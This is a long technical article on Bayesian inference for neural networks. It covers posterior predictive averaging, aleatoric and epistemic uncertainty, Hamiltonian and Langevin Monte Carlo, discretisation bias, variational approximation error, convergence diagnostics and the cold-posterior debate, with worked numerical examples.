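# Exact and approximate Bayesian inference for deep networks: Monte Carlo sampling, MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles

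## The posterior of a neural network and the predictions it gives

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fitted value for each. Ordinary training finds a single good setting of the weights and uses it for every prediction. Bayesian inference gives every possible setting a probability based on the training data, then averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by those probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the idea to David MacKay's work of 1992 and Radford Neal's of 1995. Much of its appeal is that it also measures uncertainty. Many weight settings can fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for a new input, and the spread of those predictions shows how uncertain the answer remains given the data.

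Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of useful size. Monte Carlo sampling approaches it as computation grows. MC dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles need less computation, the equivalent of between one and a handful of ordinary training runs, but each settles on an answer that differs from the exact average however long it runs. To judge how much that difference matters, we first need to define the exact average.

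### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$ to every entry. In the notation of *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023), layer $\ell$ computes $h^{(\ell)} = \phi(w^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)})$, starting from the input $h^{(0)} = x$. The vector $\theta$ denotes the list of all $d$ weights in the network.

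With $\theta$ fixed, the network is a probability model $p(y|x,\theta)$. For classification its outputs are the probabilities of the classes. For regression, in the account that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) give in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, the output is the centre of a Gaussian. Multiplying over the training examples $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$ gives the **likelihood**, the probability of the observed labels under those weights:

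$$p(\mathcal{D}|\theta) = \prod_i p(y_i|x_i,\theta).$$

For a classifier, $-\log p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)$ is the familiar cross-entropy loss.

The **prior** $p(\theta)$ is a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance $v$ for every weight, $\mathcal{N}(0, vI)$. The variance is a real modelling choice: Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used $v = 1/5$ for an image classifier and $v = 1/40$ for a text classifier. Bayes' rule then gives the **posterior**, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

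$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is the **posterior predictive**, also called the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

Each setting of the weights gives a prediction, and the integral averages these predictions in proportion to the posterior probability of each setting. Blundell and colleagues point out that this amounts to an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

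### Why the integral resists calculation

It helps to see a case where everything works. Take a model with one weight, $y = \theta x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The log of likelihood times prior is

$$-\sum_i \frac{(y_i - \theta x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\theta^2}{2v},$$

which is quadratic in $\theta$. So the posterior is itself a Gaussian, with variance $1/(\sum_i x_i^2/\sigma^2 + 1/v)$, and the prediction follows from a formula.

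Adding a single hidden unit to the model gives $y = a\tanh(bx)$ plus noise. The squared term becomes $(y_i - a\tanh(bx_i))^2$, so the exponent is no longer quadratic in the weights and the formula no longer applies. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) likewise attributes the intractability to the non-linearity of the network. The shape of the posterior also changes. Flipping the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves the function unchanged, so any peak away from zero has a mirror image. In wider networks, reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 50 units has $50!$ orderings, about $3 \times 10^{64}$. These copies don't affect the prediction, but the posterior can also have modes, separate regions of high density, whose networks give different predictions, and these are a harder problem.

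Numerical integration on a grid is the standard fallback in one or two dimensions. For a network with $d$ weights, a grid with $N$ points per axis needs $N^d$ evaluations of the network on the whole training set. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) gives 30 million as an example of the number of weights in a modern network. Even two points per axis would then require $2^{30{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations, a number with about nine million digits.

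Placing grid points only near the peak of the posterior, where the density is highest, also fails. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) explains that a region contributes its density times its volume to the integral, and in high dimensions there is almost no volume near the peak. If the space around the peak is cut into three slices per axis, the central box holds 1/3 of the volume in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. The probability therefore collects in a thin shell away from the peak, which Betancourt calls the typical set. For a standard Gaussian in 30 million dimensions, nearly all of the probability lies between 5,475 and 5,480 standard deviations from the peak, and a grid point has essentially no chance of landing there.

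What remains is to draw weight settings $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ from the posterior and average:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y|x,\theta_m).$$

The number of terms no longer depends on $d$. Samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also avoid computing the constant $p(\mathcal{D})$, since they use only the product $p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)$ and its gradient. Drawing the samples is now the difficult part.

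### The single fitted network

Ordinary training with regularisation fits into the same picture. The **MAP estimate** (maximum a posteriori) is the weight setting of highest posterior density:

$$\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_\theta \left[\log p(\mathcal{D}|\theta) - \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2v}\right].$$

The second term is the weight-decay penalty that practitioners already add to the loss, with strength $1/(2v)$. For the image classifier of Izmailov and colleagues, with $v = 1/5$ and 40,960 training images, the penalty is $2.5\,\|\theta\|^2$ on the total loss, or about $0.00006\,\|\theta\|^2$ per image. Smith and Gal (2018) make the same identification in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, but note that the solution is *a* mode of the posterior. Gradient descent on a loss with many minima may not find the lowest one, which corresponds to the highest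 mode.

Wilson argues that MAP estimation is not Bayesian, even though it uses a prior and a posterior, because it optimises instead of averaging. In effect, it replaces the posterior with a spike at $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. He concedes that this does little harm when the data pin the weights down tightly. He argues for averaging because deep networks are usually in the opposite situation, with wide valleys of low loss containing networks that make meaningfully different predictions on test data. The peak is also unrepresentative of the posterior because it lies outside the typical set, and its location, unlike the predictive integral, depends on how the model is parameterised.

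### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The average prediction alone does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from noise in the data. Smith and Gal give the example of a fair coin, for which a model should predict heads with probability one half no matter how many flips it has seen. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from having too little data to determine the weights, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

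Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with entropy. The entropy of a distribution over classes is $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero for a certain prediction and, with natural logarithms, at most $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for two classes. Then

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y|x,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\mathcal{D}}\,H\big[p(y|x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\,|\,x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

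The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between label and weights, which measures how much one expects to learn about the weights by seeing the true label for $x$. In practice, one estimates both entropies from $M$ samples of the weights and subtracts.

Suppose two posterior samples each give a probability for class A in a two-class problem:

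| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy. In the first, the two networks make confident but conflicting predictions, and more data would probably resolve the disagreement. In the second, both networks give the classes about equal probability.

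A MAP estimate amounts to a single sample, so its prediction is also the average prediction. Total and aleatoric entropy are then equal, and epistemic entropy is zero for every input, even one unlike anything in the training set. With many samples, epistemic entropy can be higher on inputs that the model gets wrong and on unfamiliar inputs. In *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) trained on 1,200 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 7 and held out 8 and 9. In a very long sampling run, the average epistemic entropy was 0.097 on test digits that the model classified correctly, 0.41 on those it got wrong, and 0.713 on unfamiliar inputs (the held-out digits and noisy images).

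Confident disagreement like that in the table's first row does occur in large networks. Izmailov and colleagues found images for which successive samples switched between giving the true class a probability near 1 and near 0. They suggest this happens because a wide prior favours networks with extreme outputs, so nearly every sample may be overconfident while the average of their predictions stays reasonable.

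Epistemic entropy can be small even when networks disagree. In the third row, the two networks favour different classes, but the epistemic entropy is only 0.020 because both predictions are diffuse. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known criticisms of the measure, and they also stress that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the chosen model class and input features. The epistemic entropy of $M$ samples also cannot exceed $\log M$, so an ensemble of five can reach at most 1.609 on a ten-class problem, where the maximum is $\log 10 \approx 2.303$.

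The results also depend on which posterior the samples come from. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a curve to 750 points concentrated in three clusters, with noise that varies along the curve. Epistemic entropy was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would help most, but total entropy did not identify those regions. The approximate posterior they used split the entropy similarly to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while ordinary variational inference did not. Any error in the approximate posterior carries over into the epistemic term, so that term is a sensitive indicator of bias.

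The same paper gives a version for regression, in which the total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means. If two samples predict 1 and 3, each with noise variance 0.5, the total variance is 1.5, of which 1 is epistemic.

### Yardsticks, costs and contenders

Comparisons between methods often use three measures. Test log-likelihood is the average, over held-out examples, of the log of the probability the method assigned to the correct answer. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A method scores well if, for example, its 80%-confident predictions are right 80% of the time. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score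 than a randomly chosen familiar one, and 0.5 is chance level.

These metrics measure how well predictions match observed outcomes, not how close they are to the exact posterior predictive distribution. Izmailov and colleagues warn that a strong benchmark score does not imply a good approximation to that distribution. Checking the approximation requires a reference posterior, which is a set of samples from a very long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run.

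The unit of computation is the **epoch**, one pass over the full training set to evaluate the likelihood and its gradient. The MAP estimate in Liang and colleagues' digit experiment took 160 epochs, while Izmailov and colleagues' reference run for image classification took the equivalent of more than 60 million.

Three methods approximate Bayesian inference with relatively little computation. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. MC dropout keeps this on at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually independent Gaussians for the weights, and optimises to find the member closest to the posterior. Deep ensembles train the same network several times, commonly five, from different random starting points and average the predictions.

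Sampling methods are designed to draw weight settings from the posterior itself. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) generates a sequence of weight settings, each from the one before, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a variant of MCMC that uses gradients to make long moves. Stochastic-gradient MCMC estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, which saves computation but, in its usual forms, introduces some bias. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of weight settings from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, discarding poor candidates and duplicating good ones.

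## What asymptotic unbiasedness guarantees

Sampling takes far more computation than the approximate methods, and people usually accept this because a sampler's answer converges to the exact posterior average as computation grows. Statisticians call such an estimator **consistent**, or asymptotically unbiased. This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computation, so its value for a finite run depends on how large the remaining errors are and whether anyone can detect them.

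### Unbiased, asymptotically unbiased, exact

Take any quantity $h(\theta)$ that depends on the weights, such as the probability $p(y|x,\theta)$ that one network gives to a label. Its posterior average is $I = \int h(\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$, and a sampler that produces $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ estimates it by

$$\hat I_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n h(\theta_k).$$

The estimate $\hat I_n$ varies with the random seed, so it has a mean and a spread. It is *unbiased* at finite $n$ if its mean equals $I$ for the $n$ actually run. An unbiased estimate can still be far from $I$, as when it uses a single draw from the posterior. $\hat I_n$ is *asymptotically unbiased* if its mean approaches $I$ as $n$ grows. Consistency also requires the spread to shrink to zero, so that a single long run can get as close to $I$ as desired. The Markov chains below have both properties under standard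 conditions. Samples are *exact* if each $\theta_k$ has precisely the posterior as its distribution.

Ordinary MCMC is consistent, but in a finite run its estimates are generally biased and its draws are not exact posterior draws. Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove the finite-run bias by running two copies of a chain, one lagging behind the other. The copies use linked random numbers so that they eventually meet and then move together. The estimate is the value of $h$ at some step $k$ plus a sum of differences in $h$ between the copies, which are zero once the copies meet. On average, this sum exactly cancels the bias remaining at step $k$. The estimate is unbiased after a finite computation, but the method doesn't produce posterior draws. Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo*, describe its output as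 a weighted collection of points in which some weights can be negative. Coupling from the past, an older technique, produces exact draws but places stronger requirements on the chain.

### Detailed balance and the accept/reject rule

Each setting in a Markov chain depends only on the one before it. Write $\pi(\theta)$ for the posterior density and $T(\theta \to \theta')$ for the density of moves from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. To be useful, the chain must have $\pi$ as its stationary distribution: if the current setting has distribution $\pi$, so does the next. A sufficient condition is **detailed balance**,

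$$\pi(\theta)\,T(\theta \to \theta') = \pi(\theta')\,T(\theta' \to \theta).$$

For a very large population of chains distributed over weight space according to the posterior, the left side is the rate at which chains move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the right side is the rate at which they move back. If the two rates are equal for every pair of settings, the distribution of chains never changes.

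Now take any convenient way of proposing moves, with density $q(\theta'|\theta)$, and write $F(\theta,\theta') = \pi(\theta)\,q(\theta'|\theta)$ for the proposed traffic from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. It will not match the return traffic $F(\theta',\theta)$ in general, so the algorithm accepts a proposal only with some probability $\alpha(\theta,\theta')$, chosen so that

$$F(\theta,\theta')\,\alpha(\theta,\theta') = F(\theta',\theta)\,\alpha(\theta',\theta).$$

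Suppose the proposals from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ are the heavier traffic. Accepting every return move, $\alpha(\theta',\theta) = 1$, wastes as little as possible, and solving for the other probability gives the ratio of return traffic to outward traffic. The same reasoning with the roles swapped covers the opposite case. Both are contained in the **Metropolis–Hastings** rule:

$$\alpha(\theta,\theta') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{F(\theta',\theta)}{F(\theta,\theta')}\right).$$

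After a rejection the chain stays at $\theta$ and counts that setting again. Staying put moves no probability anywhere, so the balance survives.

A chain with only two settings, A and B, gives a simple example. A has three times the posterior probability of B, and the chain always proposes switching to the other setting. The rule accepts every move from B to A and a third of the moves from A to B. In the long run the chain spends 75% of its time in A, and moves in the two directions are equally frequent, since $0.75 \times 1/3 = 0.25 \times 1$.

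The constant $p(\mathcal{D})$ cancels in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, but the ratio still depends on the likelihood of the full training set. Estimating that likelihood from a minibatch would add noise that breaks detailed balance.

A Markov chain can have a stationary distribution without converging to it. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a walker on the corners of a polygon. If the walker always steps clockwise, the uniform distribution is stationary, but a walker who starts at corner 0 returns there after every full circuit, so the distribution of the walker's position never converges. If there are two polygons and no passage between them, the chain has infinitely many stationary distributions, one for each way of splitting the probability between the polygons. The ergodic theorem assumes that the chain can reach every region and does not cycle.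 Under these assumptions, the distribution of $\theta_k$ converges to $\pi$ and the average $\hat I_n$ converges to $I$.

For a network posterior, Gaussian proposals satisfy the reachability condition in theory because they can land anywhere. But if a region of very low density separates two modes, the chain can still fail to cross between them in any run of practical length, as with the two polygons.

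### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

The rule works with any proposal, but most proposals are impractical for a large network. For the image classifier with 40,960 training images, a proposal that raises the regularised loss by 0.0001 per image lowers the log posterior by 4.1. If the proposal distribution is symmetric, the chance of acceptance is $e^{-4.1}$, under 2%. Random changes to the weights must therefore be tiny, so they explore the posterior slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead makes long moves along which the density hardly changes.

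Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, pictures a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the weight vector $\theta$, and the height of the surface is $U(\theta) = -\log[p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)]$, which is the regularised training loss summed over the data. The algorithm adds an artificial momentum $r$ with one entry per weight and defines the total energy

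$$H(\theta, r) = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2.$$

The joint density proportional to $e^{-H}$ is the product of the posterior for $\theta$ and a standard Gaussian for the momentum $r$. Drawing samples of the pair and discarding $r$ therefore gives samples from the posterior.

1. Draw a fresh momentum $r$ from the standard Gaussian, independently of $\theta$.
2. Simulate the puck's motion with $L$ *leapfrog* steps of size $s$. Each step makes a half update of the momentum, a full update of the position and another half update of the momentum:

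$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{s}{2}\nabla U(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + s\,r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{s}{2}\nabla U(\theta).$$

3. Accept the end point $(\theta^*, r^*)$ with probability $\min\left(1, e^{H(\theta,r) - H(\theta^*,r^*)}\right)$. Otherwise stay at $\theta$ and count it again.

The acceptance probability depends only on the energies because the leapfrog scheme makes the forward and reverse proposal densities equal, so they cancel. Running the scheme with the momentum reversed retraces the path exactly, and each update preserves volume because it shifts one variable by an amount that depends only on the other. True Hamiltonian motion conserves energy, so with perfect simulation the algorithm would accept every proposal. In practice, simulation error changes the energy, and the accept/reject step rejects some proposals as a result. Without a fresh momentum for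 each proposal, the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the chain could not reach settings where $U$ is much above the initial total energy.

Neal's example is a two-dimensional Gaussian target with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, which forms a narrow diagonal ridge. A trajectory of 25 leapfrog steps of size 0.25 travels from the lower-left end of the ridge to the upper-right end before turning back. The simulation error raises the energy by 0.41, so the end point has a 66% chance of acceptance. The standard deviation across the ridge is only 0.22, which limits the step size to about 0.45. Above that, the simulation becomes unstable and the energy grows without bound.

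Trajectory length also matters, even when the simulation is perfect. Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, shows this for a standard normal target, where moving for a time $t$ with fresh momentum $r$ gives $\theta' = \theta\cos t + r\sin t$. At $t = \pi/2$ each new setting equals the fresh momentum and is independent of the old setting, which is ideal. At $t = \pi/8$ the new setting is about $0.92\,\theta + 0.38\,r$, so the chain moves slowly. At $t = \pi$ the chain flips between $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and at $t = 2\pi$ it never moves. Neal's remedy is to choose the step size or the number of steps at random from a small interval. The No-U-Turn Sampler instead extends each trajectory until it starts to double back. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found it far easier to run reliably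 on Bayesian neural networks than hand-tuned HMC.

Each leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes one epoch. An iteration with $L$ steps therefore takes about $L$ epochs and yields at most one new sample. For real networks $L$ is large, because they need small steps and long trajectories.

### One small example with every kind of error

With $L = 1$, an HMC proposal reduces to a single formula. Writing $\varepsilon = s^2$ and $\xi$ for standard Gaussian noise,

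$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla \log \pi(\theta) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi.$$

This is a **Langevin** step, a move uphill on the log posterior plus random noise. It approximates a continuous-time process, the Langevin diffusion, whose stationary distribution is exactly $\pi$. Because the step closely resembles noisy gradient descent, a natural simplification is to repeat it without the accept/reject test, which gives the unadjusted Langevin algorithm.

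Let the target be a standard normal, so that $\nabla\log\pi(\theta) = -\theta$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The chain is then $\theta' = 0.8\,\theta + 0.632\,\xi$, which can be solved by hand and shows three errors that Chok warns people often conflate.

The start-up bias comes from the initial setting. If the chain starts at $\theta_0 = 10$, its mean after $k$ steps is $10 \times 0.8^k$, which is 1.07 after ten steps and 0.012 after thirty. An average over all $n$ settings is off by about $50/n$. The standard remedy is **burn-in**, or warm-up, where the first part of the chain is discarded. Dropping the first thirty settings here cuts the bias to about $0.06/n$. For real problems nobody knows the right length in advance, and Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, suggest discarding roughly half of each chain as a starting point.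 Running more chains does not reduce this bias, because averaging chains that all start badly and stop early reduces only the variance.

Monte Carlo error comes from using finitely many samples, and it is larger than for independent draws because successive settings resemble each other. In the example the correlation between settings $k$ steps apart is $0.8^k$. The **integrated autocorrelation time** adds these up:

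$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^\infty \rho_k = 1 + 2 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 9.$$

Nine steps of the chain match one independent draw, so 9,000 steps have an effective sample size of 1,000. The number of steps needed depends on the quantity being estimated. For $\theta^2$, which is needed to estimate the variance, the correlation at lag $k$ is $0.64^k$ and $\tau$ is only 4.6. Monte Carlo error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, more slowly than the start-up bias, so Monte Carlo error dominates in a long enough run.

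How much error to tolerate depends on the purpose. Margossian and Gelman estimated the recovery time from influenza in a school outbreak. With 4,000 draws, the median was 1.85 days and the 90% interval was 1.61 to 2.12. One run with only 40 draws, equivalent to about 20 independent draws, gave a median of 1.79 days and an interval of 1.45 to 2.18, which would lead a doctor to the same conclusion. They make a similar point about Bayesian neural networks, where the predictions need to be accurate but the individual weights do not.

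The remaining error is **discretisation bias**, and it does not shrink with time. A Langevin step multiplies the variance by $(1-\varepsilon/2)^2$ and adds $\varepsilon$, so the variance $v$ at which the chain settles satisfies

$$v = \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 v + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/4}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this is $1/0.9 = 1.11$, although the true variance is 1, so the chain converges to the wrong distribution. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this with the same target, and *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) derives the equivalent result for Gaussians with any covariance. The table compares the bias with the Monte Carlo error of the variance estimate after burn-in.

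| Draws | Monte Carlo error | Discretisation bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0034 | 0.11 |

Up to about 900 draws, sampling noise hides the bias. Beyond that, more draws reduce the noise but not the bias. Reducing the step size to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ cuts the bias to a quarter, with the variance settling at 1.026. It also raises the autocorrelation time for the mean from 9 to 39, so the sampler needs about four times as many steps to estimate the mean with the same precision.

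The accept/reject test removes the bias completely. For this target the Metropolis–Hastings probability simplifies to

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\frac{\varepsilon}{8}\left(\theta'^2 - \theta^2\right)}\right).$$

The algorithm accepts every move towards the centre and rejects some moves away from it. For example, it accepts a step from 1 to 2 with 86% probability. Overall it rejects only about one proposal in fifty, which is enough to reduce the variance from 1.11 to exactly 1.

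For a target with $d$ independent coordinates, the exponents add up, so the acceptance rate falls as $d$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ still at 0.4, it drops from 98% at $d = 1$ to about 32% at $d = 1{,}000$ and 0.16% at $d = 10{,}000$. Larger networks therefore need smaller steps to keep the acceptance rate up, and the chain needs more steps to cover the same distance.

The unadjusted chain never rejects a proposal, but its error also grows with the number of coordinates. The formula in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, gives 0.0029 per coordinate here, or 2.9 for a thousand coordinates.

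Whether that total matters is less clear. The variance of any single coordinate is 1.11 regardless of $d$, and *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) shows that the step may not need to be very small when the quantity of interest depends on only a few coordinates. A network's prediction depends on many weights, so the result does not transfer directly. Chok still lists approximate prediction with Bayesian neural networks among the cases where skipping the correction can be sensible, if one repeats the run with several step sizes and checks that the conclusions hold.

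### Why a fixed family is different

Variational inference also leaves an error that more computation cannot remove, and it has no step size that could be shrunk to reduce that error. More optimisation brings the fit closer to the best member of the chosen family, but that member still differs from the posterior if the posterior lies outside the family.

Neal's ridge-shaped target shows how wrong a variational approximation can be. Its two variables each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. HMC recovers the variance of 1 as the chain lengthens. By the usual variational criterion, the best pair of independent Gaussians has variance $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$ each, less than a tenth of the true value. More optimisation steps would not change this result, and drawing more samples from the fitted distribution would only estimate 0.0975 more precisely. Closing the gap requires a richer family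 of approximating distributions. Klein describes variational inference as trading asymptotic exactness for scalability.

A consistent method can still be less accurate than an inconsistent one for a given amount of compute. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and consistency only ensures that this sum eventually goes to zero. In the normal example, a method that always returned 1.11 for the variance would be more accurate than the corrected Langevin chain at 100 draws, where the chain's Monte Carlo error is about 0.3. The chain becomes more accurate somewhere short of 1,000 draws. For a network where each draw takes hundreds or thousands of epochs, reaching that crossover may require more compute than anyone has, and locating it requires measurement.

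### No bound and no certificate

We can calculate how fast the start-up bias disappears in the normal example, but usually not for a neural network posterior. Theorists measure the distance to the target by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Atchadé and Jacob explain that many chains have been proved to satisfy a bound of the form $b(t)$ on this distance after $t$ steps, where $b(t)$ goes to zero. The bound typically contains constants that nobody can evaluate, so we can't compute it for a particular $t$. Run lengths used in practice offer little guidance either, since those Atchadé and Jacob cite range from a few dozen sweeps to a trillion iterations.

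*Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) calls the lack of specific bounds on mixing time (the time a chain needs to get close to its target) a barrier to using Bayesian neural networks. It studies when sampling takes only polynomial time for networks with a single hidden layer. Commonly used deep networks lie well outside that setting.

Without a bound, practitioners look for signs of trouble in the samples themselves. The most common diagnostic, $\hat R$, runs several chains from different starting points and compares the variance between the chains' averages, $B$, with the variance within chains, $W$:

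$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{B}{W}},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples per chain. Values close to 1, by a common rule below 1.01, indicate that the chains agree.

Agreement between chains can mislead in at least two ways. If a starting point leads to some important mode only one time in ten, four chains will all miss that mode with probability $0.9^4$, about 66%, and may then agree perfectly. $\hat R$ also cannot detect discretisation bias. Four long unadjusted Langevin chains with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ would all give a variance near 1.11, and $\hat R$ would be close to 1. Margossian and Gelman note that the variance of an estimate can be measured but that no good estimator of its bias exists. They see the lack of any guarantee that the bias has vanished, rather than the bias itself, as the main limitation of MCMC.

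A better diagnostic is unlikely to solve this problem in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) consider a diagnostic that receives the rule that generates the chain, a starting state, a time $t$ and a correct upper limit on the mixing time. It has to distinguish a chain that is close to its stationary distribution at time $t$ from one that is still far away at some multiple of $t$. They prove that this is at least as hard as every problem in statistical zero knowledge, a class that complexity theorists believe has no efficient general algorithm. The task is harder still if it covers all starting states. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a reliable check for a particular network posterior, but no general-purpose test can be both fast and always right unless that belief is mistaken.

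Coupled chains partly get around the problem because we can observe how long two copies of a chain take to meet. This meeting time gives information about how quickly the chain converges, and estimates built from the coupled chains have no start-up bias. However, Atchadé and Jacob warn that both the computing time and the variance can be prohibitive. Two copies that settle in separate modes of a network posterior may take an impractically long time to meet, and there is no estimate until they do.

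## The case for an exact posterior, premise by premise

Full sampling is expensive, and nobody can certify that a particular run has converged. The argument for wanting the exact posterior anyway rests on four premises:

1. If the prior and likelihood are right, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log loss of any prediction rule.
2. A cheap method's answer differs from the exact one by an unknown amount, in an unknown direction.
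3. The error of a consistent method shrinks as its user spends more computation.
4. An accurate posterior separates faults of the model from faults of the inference, and it gives a standard for judging cheap methods.

The optimality claim is a theorem, so any challenge to it must target its premises. An experiment published in 2020 did this, and much of the later literature responds to it.

### The proof and its condition

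Suppose the true weights $\theta$ really are a draw from the prior, and the network with those weights generates both the training labels and a new label $y$. Given the data, $\theta$ then has the posterior as its distribution, so $y$ has the posterior predictive distribution. Write $p(y)$ for that distribution, and let $q(y)$ be any competing prediction. The expected log loss of $q$ is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H[p] + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

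The entropy $H[p]$ is the same for every $q$. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, and it cannot be negative. Since $\log t \le t - 1$,

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) \;\le\; 0,$$

with equality only when $q = p$. The argument holds for every dataset and every input, so it also holds on average over them. This property is called **Bayes optimality**.

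For example, suppose the posterior puts half its weight on a network that gives class A a probability of 0.9 and half on one that gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.693. Using the 0.9 network alone has an expected loss of 1.204, because half the time the other network is the true one and the 0.9 prediction is badly wrong. If the 0.9 network is the true one, though, its own predictions have an expected loss of only 0.325, which is better than the average. The theorem applies to the expected loss averaged over the truths the prior allows, not to each truth separately.

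A model is **misspecified** when the real labels do not come from it. If they come from another distribution $r(y)$, the best prediction is $r$, and the proof gives no reason to expect the posterior predictive to be near it. Other rules can then predict better, including rules with no Bayesian justification.

### Sharpened posteriors that predict better

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared the posterior with sharpened versions of itself. They raised the whole density to a power set by a temperature $T$:

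$$p_T(\theta|\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior at $T = 1$. Below 1 it is "cold" and more concentrated, and at $T = 0$ only the MAP estimates remain. A temperature of 0.01 has the same effect as copying every training example 100 times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by 100. If the model is right, counting the evidence 100 times should not improve predictions.

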